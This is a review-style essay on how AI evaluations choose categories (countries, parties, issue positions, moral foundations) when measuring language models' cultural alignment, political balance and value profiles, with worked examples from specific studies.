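Many tests treat a country's average answer as the view of its culture. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that this hides disagreement within countries and say it is unclear how to address this. Social scientists disagree about how much values depend on nationality. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than demographic groups or shared religions do.

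*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models. It compares ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. For each person, it calculates how close a model's usual answers are to that person's own, then averages these scores by country and by 15 social characteristics, including education, income and religion.

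The gap between the best- and worst-represented countries, Sweden and Bulgaria, was 0.090, while the widest gap within any social characteristic was 0.051, between Protestants and Muslims. Population differences in age, education and so on explain little of the variation between countries. Reweighting the respondents to give every country a similar mix of these characteristics hardly changed the spread. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation between countries fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

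Wightman and colleagues also measured how well country and social characteristics predicted individual scores. Country alone explained 7 to 28 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, at least about as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 per cent, so dividing people only by country misses much of the predictable variation.

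When the researchers kept only 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less than the social characteristics did for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. It still explained much more for Claude Opus 4.6. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions on practical issues may reflect a country's political climate and media. A researcher who asks about those issues will therefore find stronger evidence for national categories than one who asks about personal values.

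In this study, scores varied more between models than between countries, with overall model scores ranging from 0.58 to 0.75. Models with widely separated scores would probably rank in the same order if a different country were used. However, part of the lead of the highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.7, may reflect the scoring rule, because it tended to answer at the middle of the scale, which is never far from anyone's answer.

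A country can also contain several cultures. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) compared five countries with little ethnic diversity, including Japan and Greece, with five more diverse ones, including Malaysia and the United States. It used a method from anthropology that estimates a group's shared answers and how strongly its members agree on them. The models' shared answers matched people's at rates that did not differ significantly between the two sets of countries. The strength of agreement differed, but clearly in only one of 12 subject areas, happiness and well-being. There the models agreed with one another much less than people did in the less diverse countries, and only slightly less in the more diverse ones. Comparing average answers would have missed this difference. The evidence is limited because each set had only five countries and ethnic diversity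 is only a rough guide to how many cultures a country has.

Wu and Bodhwani point out that religious and linguistic communities often span several countries. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) rejects survey statistics as a measure of culture, arguing that people of different classes and education levels usually share a culture even when their survey answers differ. On this view, a model could match a country's opinions perfectly without understanding its culture.

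Countries' values also overlap heavily. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) calculates the share of people in each country who are in favour of each topic in the World Values Survey. For most pairs of the countries it studies, these shares correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model that tracks opinion in one country will therefore track it fairly well in many others, so a high score for one country is weak evidence that the model has learned anything specific to that country.

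Grouping countries into larger cultural regions requires choosing which cultural dimensions to compare. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by six dimensions, such as individualism, and then by every smaller set of those dimensions. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the original ones little better than chance. Researchers also mix countries, regions and demographic groups. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tests ten groups, among them Germans, Latin Americans, women, people over 30 and old people. An old German woman belongs to four of these groups, so a plain average over the ten would count her views four times.

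### The case for the pollsters' categories

Despite these problems, survey categories have advantages that a list made for a single AI test usually lacks. They are public, so other researchers can check a result or repeat the test with a newer model. They can also draw on what respondents say, as well as what the pollster expects. Pew's staff, for example, often ask open-ended questions first, use the replies to choose the answer options, and then try out the wording in focus groups and interviews.

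The human figures also come from large samples. Each Pew survey in OpinionQA has about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents, weighted to correct for groups who are less likely to take part. The European Social Survey has repeated many of its questions since 2002, so researchers can see whether a gap between a model and the public comes from a change in the model or in opinion. Fixed categories also make it harder for researchers to try several divisions and report the most striking one.

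But the same categories may not mean the same thing in every country. Alemán and Woods warned in 2016 that the World Values Survey's value scales do not support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Other researchers have found better evidence that the European Social Survey's short values questionnaire is comparable across countries. Human data also go out of date. OpinionQA's newest answers are from 2021, so a model that matches today's public could score lower as a result.

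### Finer groups and smaller samples

One response to disagreement within groups is to divide people further, for example by age and religion within each country. This can expose errors that cancel out in the average, but it soon leaves too few respondents in each group. Pew's 2017 survey on guns had 4,168 respondents. Dividing them by OpinionQA's four regions, two sexes, four age bands and six levels of education gives 192 cells, with an average of about 22 people in each. If opinion in a cell that size is evenly split, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Adding five racial groups leaves about four people per cell. Combining all 12 OpinionQA attributes would produce about 83 million cells.

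Statisticians often deal with small cells by partial pooling, which combines a group's own figure with the figure for a larger population:

estimate = w × group figure + (1 − w) × overall figure, where w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of respondents in the group, and k is the variation within groups divided by the variation between them. Suppose 50 per cent of the public supports a policy, and groups typically differ from that figure by about 10 points. For a yes-or-no question, k is then about 25. If eight of ten respondents in a small group support the policy, w is 10/(10 + 25), or 0.29, and the estimate is 59 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the sample. If 800 of 1,000 respondents support it, w is 0.98 and the estimate is 79 per cent.

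Pooling reduces chance errors, but it also makes small groups look more like everyone else, even when their views really differ. The researcher must also decide which larger population to pool each small group with. Pooling young Muslims in Germany with other young Germans could give a different estimate from pooling them with older German Muslims.

More elaborate versions add up separate effects for age, religion, region and so on, which works best if the effects do not depend much on one another. Wightman and colleagues offer some evidence that this condition holds in Europe. Letting the social characteristics interact improved their predictions of alignment only slightly for nearly all the models. They conclude that there seem to be no large groups, defined by a combination of characteristics, whose alignment differs from what the separate effects would predict.

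Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use public statistics on age, gender, education, religion and ethnicity to divide each country into groups, without needing survey answers for each group. A language model then writes several perspectives for each group, and the researchers average the answers that follow from them. The statistics usually give the share for each attribute separately, so the researchers multiply the shares. If 20 per cent of a country is over 65 and 30 per cent has a degree, they estimate that 6 per cent is over 65 and has a degree, although older people may be less likely to have one. The results are still compared with human answers for the whole country, so a better score does not show that the answers for each group are right.

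### VITAL and shared sources

Wu and colleagues tested their method on GlobalOpinionQA and on VITAL, a health benchmark. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) built VITAL by using a language model to select items about health from existing collections, including GlobalOpinionQA, OpinionQA and Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values that bear on everyday situations. Human annotators who checked a tenth of the items agreed in about 80 per cent of cases, so the boundaries of the category "health" are themselves uncertain.

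VITAL addresses all three aims of pluralism. Shetty and colleagues used it to test Modular Pluralism, a method in which a main model draws on smaller models trained on texts from particular communities. On the Overton part, models that were just asked to be pluralistic usually covered more of the listed values than models using Modular Pluralism. The highest coverage was 41 per cent.

The distributional part of VITAL has 1,857 questions, which are either moral scenarios or poll questions. The poll questions, their answer options and the national figures come from GlobalOpinionQA. Wu and colleagues describe VITAL as a subset of GlobalOpinionQA and report that their method has a lower error than Modular Pluralism on both datasets, by 8 to 26 per cent across four models. The VITAL result shows that the advantage extends to questions about health and the environment, but it does not independently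 confirm the GlobalOpinionQA result, because any fault in the original answer options or in the division by country affects both.

Their other checks are more informative about robustness. They weighted the groups within each country by population, equally, or in favour of small groups, and their method beat Modular Pluralism under all three weightings. It also did better under three distance measures, including one that takes the order of the options into account. One closer comparison reversed when the topic changed. With Mistral 7B, a prompt that only named the country had a lower error than Modular Pluralism on GlobalOpinionQA (0.322 against 0.329) but a higher one on VITAL (0.365 against 0.357).

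Independent confirmation requires different questions and respondents. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly because so many studies had used the World Values Survey and models had probably memorised its published results. They still found that models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated people, as Santurkar and colleagues had found for OpenAI's feedback-trained models in the United States. The two studies used different pollsters and answer options, and tested different generations of models.

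## Political balance tests: two parties, many parties or positions on each issue

Tests of political balance are narrower than opinion surveys. They measure whether a model treats opposing sides alike, so each test needs a list of sides. Most US tests use two camps, either Democrats and Republicans or liberals and conservatives. A Swedish study compares models with eight parties, and a 2026 US study groups people separately on each issue by the position they take.

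### Two US camps

Model Slant, a 2025 study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, relies on the judgement of ordinary people. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the team put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who judged whether the answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises 180,126 of these judgements. Members of both parties thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

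Democrats and Republicans agree on the direction of slant, so the result holds whichever party the raters belong to. But it still depends on the scale both groups use. On that scale, an answer that neither party would give, such as a libertarian case for cutting both welfare and the police, may look as free of slant as one that presents both parties' arguments. Hall acknowledges, in an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business, that perceptions are an imperfect measure of slant.

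The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a mid-2026 Washington Post test of six models, which sorted the arguments in their answers into left-leaning and right-leaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Arya (which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative) in 50 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 7 per cent of its answers and presented both sides in the other 93 per cent.

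This is in effect a coverage score with two categories. An answer that presents one side scores 0.5 and an answer that presents both scores 1, so Gemini's average is about 0.97 and Claude's about 0.79. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a summary on a news aggregator, traces the questions to the Model Slant research. If the newspaper used 30 questions, as the percentages suggest, Claude's and Grok's results differ by one answer.

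A two-sided list also determines which views earn an answer credit. When the newspaper asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. That argument counts towards balance if support for conquest is one of the two sides. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer may not be better.

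Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests how models respond to requests from opposing camps. A pair of prompts might ask for help with the Democrats' health policy and then with the Republicans'. If the model writes three careful paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other, it gets a low score for even-handedness. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

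Anthropic also measured how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Llama 4 had come last on even-handedness and Gemini 2.5 Pro first, but Llama 4 acknowledged the opposing view more often, in 31 per cent of its answers. Both measures used the same answers and the same two camps, so the reversal comes from the change in criterion. Paired prompts mainly test steerable pluralism, while measuring acknowledgement of the other side comes closer to testing Overton pluralism.

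Anthropic lists several limits of its own test, including its focus on US politics. The test also gives every pair equal weight, however much the topic matters to voters. In October 2026 the company reported 99 per cent for three newer Claude models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI models. The site found no number of pairs, grader or margin of error for the new result on the Anthropic pages it checked. The rise from 94 or 95 per cent may therefore reflect better models, a different set-up or both.

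OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some of which come from the platforms of the major US parties. Each topic has five versions: liberal and emotionally charged, liberal, neutral, conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged. These versions make finer distinctions than "left" and "right", but they all fall on a single scale from liberal to conservative. OpenAI had a model grade the answers for five faults, such as expressing personal political opinions or covering one side more fully.

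The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged prompts produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and few users ask slanted political questions, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers them. OpenAI tested only its own models, so its results cannot be used to check the other tests' rankings of companies.

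### Eight Swedish parties

With more than two parties, a model can be far from one without being close to another. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models ahead of Sweden's September 2026 parliamentary election in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*. They chose ten issues themselves and took 97 more from three voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties by comparing their answers to the same questions. They combined each issue with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and LinkedIn posts, and with neutral, positive and negative wording. This gave 148,302 texts in Swedish across the six models.

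Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five stances, from "only pro" to "only con", or marked them as refusals. The researchers planned to have people check 540 of the labels but had not finished. They compared the models with parties using the neutral prompts on the 97 issues for which they had every party's position. A model's score on an issue, b, is its average stance over the writing tasks, from −2 for complete opposition to +2 for complete support. A party's position, p, can be −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. The distance between model and party is the average of |b − p| over the issues.

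All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the main party of the left, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. However, Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, who lead the right. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the results as a finding about the political middle, although the study has no left–right scale on which to locate one. Bruinsma said the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape", but a model can appear to be there for several reasons.

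A model can score near zero by writing mostly neutral text. Most of GPT's texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with only nine issues for Grok. A score can also be near zero because supportive and opposing texts cancel out. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok produced 12 supportive texts, 25 neutral ones and 37 opposing ones, which average −0.46.

Opposing positions can also cancel out across issues. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. The wording of the prompts may explain this. The study's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support, and no model mostly opposed any proposal in response to the neutral prompts. A model that supports every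 proposal it is given will look closest to the party that agrees with the most proposals on the list, whatever that party stands for.

The distance also depends on how firmly a party takes its positions. When b lies between −1 and +1,

|b − p| = |p| − b × (sign of p).

The first term is the strength of the party's position and the second is the model's agreement with it. A model that was neutral on everything would be at a distance of 2 from a party that always took the strongest positions and 1 from a party that always took mild ones, whichever policies the parties supported. Part of the Social Democrats' small lead could therefore come from milder positions, especially for GPT.

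From 2022 to 2026 the Moderates, Christian Democrats and Liberals governed with the support of the Sweden Democrats. To show the effect of merging parties, the table averages each model's published distances to these four parties and to the other four, counting every party equally.

| Model | Closest party | Government side | Other four parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Social Democrats | 1.67 | 1.57 |
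| DeepSeek | Social Democrats | 1.69 | 1.57 |
| Gemini | Social Democrats | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Mistral | Social Democrats | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| GPT | Social Democrats | 1.63 | 1.61 |
| Grok | Social Democrats | 1.58 | 1.70 |

All six models have the same closest party, but when the parties are grouped into two blocs, Grok is closer to the government side and the other five are closer to the opposition. The placement of the Center Party, which stands between the Social Democrats and the Liberals in the researchers' ordering, is debatable. Moving it to the right-hand bloc reverses GPT's lean but not those of the other five models. GPT's average distance is then 1.61 from the right and 1.64 from the left. This would change a headline about which side each model favours, although the differences are small and may not be statistically significant.

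Bruinsma and colleagues note that all models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar US study. They suggest that the Swedish results differ because Sweden is generally further to the left. The number of parties may also contribute to the difference. If we compare only the Social Democrats and the Moderates, five of the six models are closer to the Social Democrats and Grok is tied, which looks much more like the US result.

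Studies with many parties can also disagree with one another. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested popular models with the questions of a voting advice application from the 2022 election. The chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026). Both countries have many parties, so the studies may have reached different conclusions more because one asked for a voting recommendation and the other for an essay on the euro, which are very different tasks.

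### Sides that change with the issue

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes the PARETO study, which uses 20 controversial US issues and asks each participant which of two positions they hold on the issue at hand. A Republican who supports a carbon tax is therefore grouped with the tax's other supporters. The study defines neutrality by how much people on each side approve of an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the answers on the frontier, the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides has maximum equal approval.

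To apply the definition, the researchers took 200 questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged, and generated eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each argued one side's case, and the third was a balanced answer with one short paragraph for each side. In all, 7,434 Americans each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval across the 20 issues on a scale from 0 to 1.

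| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default answers and the balanced answers both have a gap of only 0.01 between the two sides' approval, but both sides like the balanced answers better. A test that measured only the gap would rate the two as equally neutral. The study identifies the answer with maximum equal approval for each of the 20 issues, and the balanced answer won on 12. On each side, the balanced answer's average approval was only 0.06 lower than that of an answer arguing that side's case.

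The default answers of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama leaned liberal by 0.06 to 0.12, with an average of 0.09. But on school vouchers and whether the Constitution should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers were more popular with the conservative side. Grok's average gap was small, but its lean varied widely by issue. Its answers leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Each combination of issue and answer type received about 186 ratings, split between the two sides, so some of the smaller reversals could be due to chance.

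Some people objected to balance itself. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer on abortion than for an answer that took their side, and liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower for the balanced answer on police funding.

The researchers chose the two sides by looking for a common survey question that captured the main disagreement. They found three candidates for gun control. One contrasted gun rights with controlling gun violence, another was about stricter laws, and the third contrasted the right to own guns with controlling ownership. They preferred the third because its two positions seemed most distinct, and adapted it to contrast stricter controls with broad Second Amendment rights. A gun owner who wants stricter background checks might choose "stricter laws" in the second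 question and "the right to own guns" in the third.

On abortion, a Pew Research Center survey offers four positions: legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most and illegal in all. PARETO merges them into two, which could change which answer wins. Suppose, hypothetically, that one answer has an approval of 0.68 on both sides and another has 0.66 on both. The first wins. Splitting the people who want abortion to be legal into two equally large groups, "all cases" and "most cases", could reverse this. If the first answer's approval is 0.60 in one group and 0.76 in the other, while the second's is 0.66 in both, the second becomes the answer with maximum equal approval. Its approval is the same in all three groups, and the first answer no longer has higher approval in every group.

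The researchers checked other parts of their method, but kept the same two sides in every check. They measured the gap between the sides as a difference, as a ratio and by the approval of the less satisfied side, and the balanced answer won equally often each time. The main results also held when they replaced "I approve of this AI response" with statements about fairness, bias or inclusion.

The researchers acknowledge that an issue may have more than two major positions and that people may disagree about who should count as a side. This choice matters a great deal because their definition gives a side that 10 per cent of people hold as much influence as one that 90 per cent hold. They see this as protecting minorities, who often have less power. They propose counting a position as a side when enough people hold it, and suggest proportional clustering to find such positions.

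### What the choice of sides explains

The tests disagree most visibly about OpenAI's models.

| Test | Sides | Task | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Slant | Democrats and Republicans | Political questions | Most slanted | Most neutral | – |
| Paired prompts | Two opposing requests | Help for each camp | 89% even-handed | 97% | 96% |
| Washington Post | Left and right | Short answers | 80% only left | 7% | 40% |
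| Swedish study | Eight parties | Writing tasks | Neutral on 77 of 107 issues | 43 | 9 |
| PARETO | Two positions per issue | Reddit questions | Liberal lean of 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

OpenAI's models look the most slanted, or close to it, in three of the US tests' comparisons, yet GPT was the most neutral in the Swedish study. That study's use of eight parties cannot explain the difference, because the researchers counted neutral texts before comparing any text with a party. The difference must come from the task, the language or the model version. Answer length may also matter. AInauten reports that the Washington Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, whereas the Swedish study allowed long essays.

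Instructions and questions can also change the result while the sides stay the same. When Westwood and colleagues told models to answer neutrally, participants saw less slant. In PARETO, answers to charged questions received lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

Scores also depend on the grader. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs as graders, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85 per cent. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The choice of grader may therefore partly explain why Llama came last.

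Agreement between AI graders does not rule out a shared bias. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2 per cent of "Far Left" content but only 2.0 per cent of "Far Right" content. A grader with these biases could label a balanced answer left-leaning and miss a strong slant to the right.

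The choice of sides has its clearest effect in the Swedish distances, where merging parties changes the conclusion about the same texts. PARETO's ratings would allow a similar check, because the researchers recruited participants by political affiliation and also asked for their position on each issue. Grouping the same ratings by affiliation instead would show how much of each model's lean depends on using issue positions.

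### The case for party categories

Voters choose between parties, which combine positions on many issues into programmes that a government can carry out. If a chatbot used by millions of people consistently favours one party, it could affect who governs, so testers have a good reason to measure party bias directly. Party positions are also on the public record, so others can check how a researcher has coded them.

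Party categories also let researchers add up results across issues. A model might lean slightly towards the same party on 30 issues, and a researcher examining each issue separately could dismiss each lean as noise. PARETO itself labels the two sides of each issue liberal and conservative to calculate its averages. Its data give some support for this, since the strongest pattern in participants' positions across the 20 issues was the liberal–conservative divide.

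However, the same data show that this divide leaves out a lot. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers on the four issues they saw. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main divide. Someone who supports both has clear opinions, but neither US party represents that combination.

Party categories also omit any view that no party holds, however many people share it. If every party supports a policy, a model that never mentions the objections to it will look balanced. Having more parties only reduces this problem. Sweden's eight parties offer more combinations of positions than two would, but the voting advice applications still record each party as for or against, so the comparison leaves out any compromise that all eight reject.

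Parties' positions also change. Bruinsma and colleagues point out that the Social Democrats have shifted to the right on crime and defence. A model could therefore move closer to or further from the party over the years even if its texts never changed. Although useful for studying an election, this is misleading for someone tracking whether the model has changed.

### The US neutrality requirement

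In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that should not shape a model's answers. Although the word "nonpartisan" suggests the two main parties, the order does not use them as the test of neutrality or list any other opposing sides that a model must balance.

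Hall observed in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort did not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance on writing the order's principles into contracts. This guidance relies largely on documents that suppliers provide about their models and does not prescribe a standard list of sides.

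*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's own evaluations all look for a liberal or conservative slant in the US sense. Two tests that use these same categories can still lead a buyer to different conclusions. A model that writes equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans does well on a test with paired prompts, but it can do badly on a test with open questions if it answers those with only left-leaning arguments.

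## Moral and value inventories: how many values there are to count

Tests of political balance can take their sides from elections and opinion polls, but values have no such ready-made list. Researchers who want to count values either use a list from psychology, where questionnaires sort moral judgements into a few categories, or have a language model write one.

### How psychologists arrive at a list

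The best-known list comes from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. It holds that cultures build their moralities on five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire uses six items per foundation to measure how much weight a person gives it.

To build such a questionnaire, psychologists ask people to rate many statements. They then use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying factors that would explain why people who agree with one statement tend to agree with certain others. For statement i, the model is

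answer_i = λ_i1 F_1 + λ_i2 F_2 + … + λ_ik F_k + error.

F_1 to F_k are a person's scores on the k factors, and each λ, called a loading, measures how strongly a factor is linked to the statement. If six statements about suffering load heavily on one factor and weakly on the rest, researchers can average the answers to them into a care score. The calculation works for many values of k, so researchers choose k based on theory, how well each version fits the data, or both.

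Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). They chose six categories at the start, splitting fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match contributions). They wrote 116 statements and cut them to 36 over several surveys, dropping those that loaded weakly on the intended factor, loaded on several factors or repeated another statement. The six factors fit the final version well, partly because the team had removed statements that blurred the boundaries, including the last 14 based on the same data used to test the fit. Some blurring remains. For example, "It makes me happy when people are recognized on their merits" counts towards proportionality but loads more strongly on authority (0.40) than on proportionality (0.27).

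Psychologists also test whether a list works across cultures. They check first whether the same statements group together in each country, then whether the loadings match, and finally whether people from different countries with the same underlying score give the same answers. Countries' averages can be compared only if the list passes the last test. The original questionnaire often fails well before that. The review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that the five-factor model produced no usable solution in a study of 27 countries.

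The revised version did better among 3,902 people in 19 countries. Five of its six foundations passed a test that tolerates some differences between countries, while the sixth, purity, failed on the comparison of averages. When Atari and colleagues required the same six-factor structure in every country, two of four fit measures fell just below the minimum for an acceptable fit set in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026).

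### Lists that disagree

Other researchers have divided morality differently. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) identified seven foundations from 11,496 people's answers to the original questionnaire. They kept care and fairness whole, but separated purity from sanctity and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country. A British study that Atari and colleagues cite found that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, were enough. The number can also depend on the questionnaire. In a Dutch student sample, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* found that five foundations fitted the answers to one questionnaire but were too many for a short version of another.

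The list may grow further. Musa and colleagues plan to test whether loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country are separate in Germany. They also note that others have explored liberty, honour and ownership as foundations.

*Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict* (van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, 2024) relates politics to morality-as-cooperation, the theory that moral rules solve problems of cooperation. The theory's seven categories are family, group loyalty, reciprocity, bravery, deference, fair division and property. This list has no separate category for purity, and it includes bravery and property, which are not separate categories in the original foundations. A researcher therefore cannot convert one list into the other just by splitting and merging categories.

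The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory covers broader life goals, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It had ten values in 1992 and nineteen in 2012, according to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers could separate only seven with the short questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle with no sharp boundaries between neighbours such as conformity and tradition, so the number of divisions is partly a matter of convenience.

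### What splitting fairness could do to a profile

The following figures, on a scale from 1 to 5, are invented to show how the split could change a model's apparent politics. In this example, the model is equally far from liberals and conservatives on every other foundation.

| | Equality | Proportionality | Fairness (average of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Conservatives | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
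| Model | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

With one fairness category, the model is 0.1 from liberals and 0.3 from conservatives, so it looks slightly liberal. With two categories, its average distance is 1.3 from liberals and 0.3 from conservatives. The model reaches a liberal-looking total by favouring merit over equality, which the merged score doesn't show. If the two groups were countries, the same arithmetic would change which culture the model appeared to match.

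The split also affects summary scores. Researchers often compare the "individualizing" foundations (originally care and fairness) with the "binding" ones (loyalty, authority and purity). *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that US liberals tend to rate the individualizing group well above the binding group, while conservatives weigh the foundations more evenly. Suppose the model scores 4.0 on care and 3.0 on each of the original binding foundations. Under the old list, its individualizing average is 3.8 and its binding average is 3.0, a gap of 0.8 in the liberal direction. Musa and colleagues place equality in the individualizing group and proportionality in the binding group, which changes the averages to 3.3 and 3.4 and eliminates that gap.

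A real profile might change less. The original questionnaire has its own fairness items, and a score on those need not equal the average of equality and proportionality. The political difference is also clearer for equality than for proportionality. Liberals valued equality more in Atari and colleagues' data, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures*, while *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a bridge between left and right.

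The merged category also loses more information in some countries than in others. Atari and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 between equality and proportionality, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium, where a person's score on one barely predicts the other, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

### Language models as respondents

Several recent studies have given these questionnaires to language models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the five-foundation version in six languages and found that the same model's profile can change with the language. Its main evidence is how models reason about moral decisions, with the profiles as a supplementary check. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer as assigned characters. One character raised the scores for authority and purity, and another lowered most foundations.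 These shifts may be desirable when testing steerable pluralism, but they make it hard to speak of a model's own moral profile.

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used the six-foundation version and collected 50 sets of answers for each combination of model and culture. Its results for equality and proportionality have no direct equivalent in the studies that report a single fairness score, even when those studies tested the same models.

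A more basic problem is that models' answers may not group together as people's do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews evidence that human factor structures fit models' answers to personality questionnaires poorly, and that value questionnaires have similar problems. One cause is a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, a bias of up to 1.5 scale points. The usual index of consistency within each category could still look good, so a researcher who checked only that index would have missed the problem.

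In the broadest study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including values, personality and well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. One component explained 47.1 per cent of the variation in these scores, and the next explained 12.0 per cent. Models at one end of the first component readily endorsed statements about feelings and bodily experiences, while those at the other end tended to give more socially desirable answers. Two models can therefore differ on many questionnaires largely because one more readily describes itself as having an inner life.

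Plisiecki and colleagues compared models with one another but did not run the same analysis on people, so their figure does not show that models have fewer dimensions than humans. They also reduced each questionnaire to one score, so their analysis does not show whether separate moral foundations exist within models' answers. Some evidence supports the human categories. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a method that infers values from models' free text and largely reproduces Schwartz's circle, so the questionnaire format may be part of the problem.

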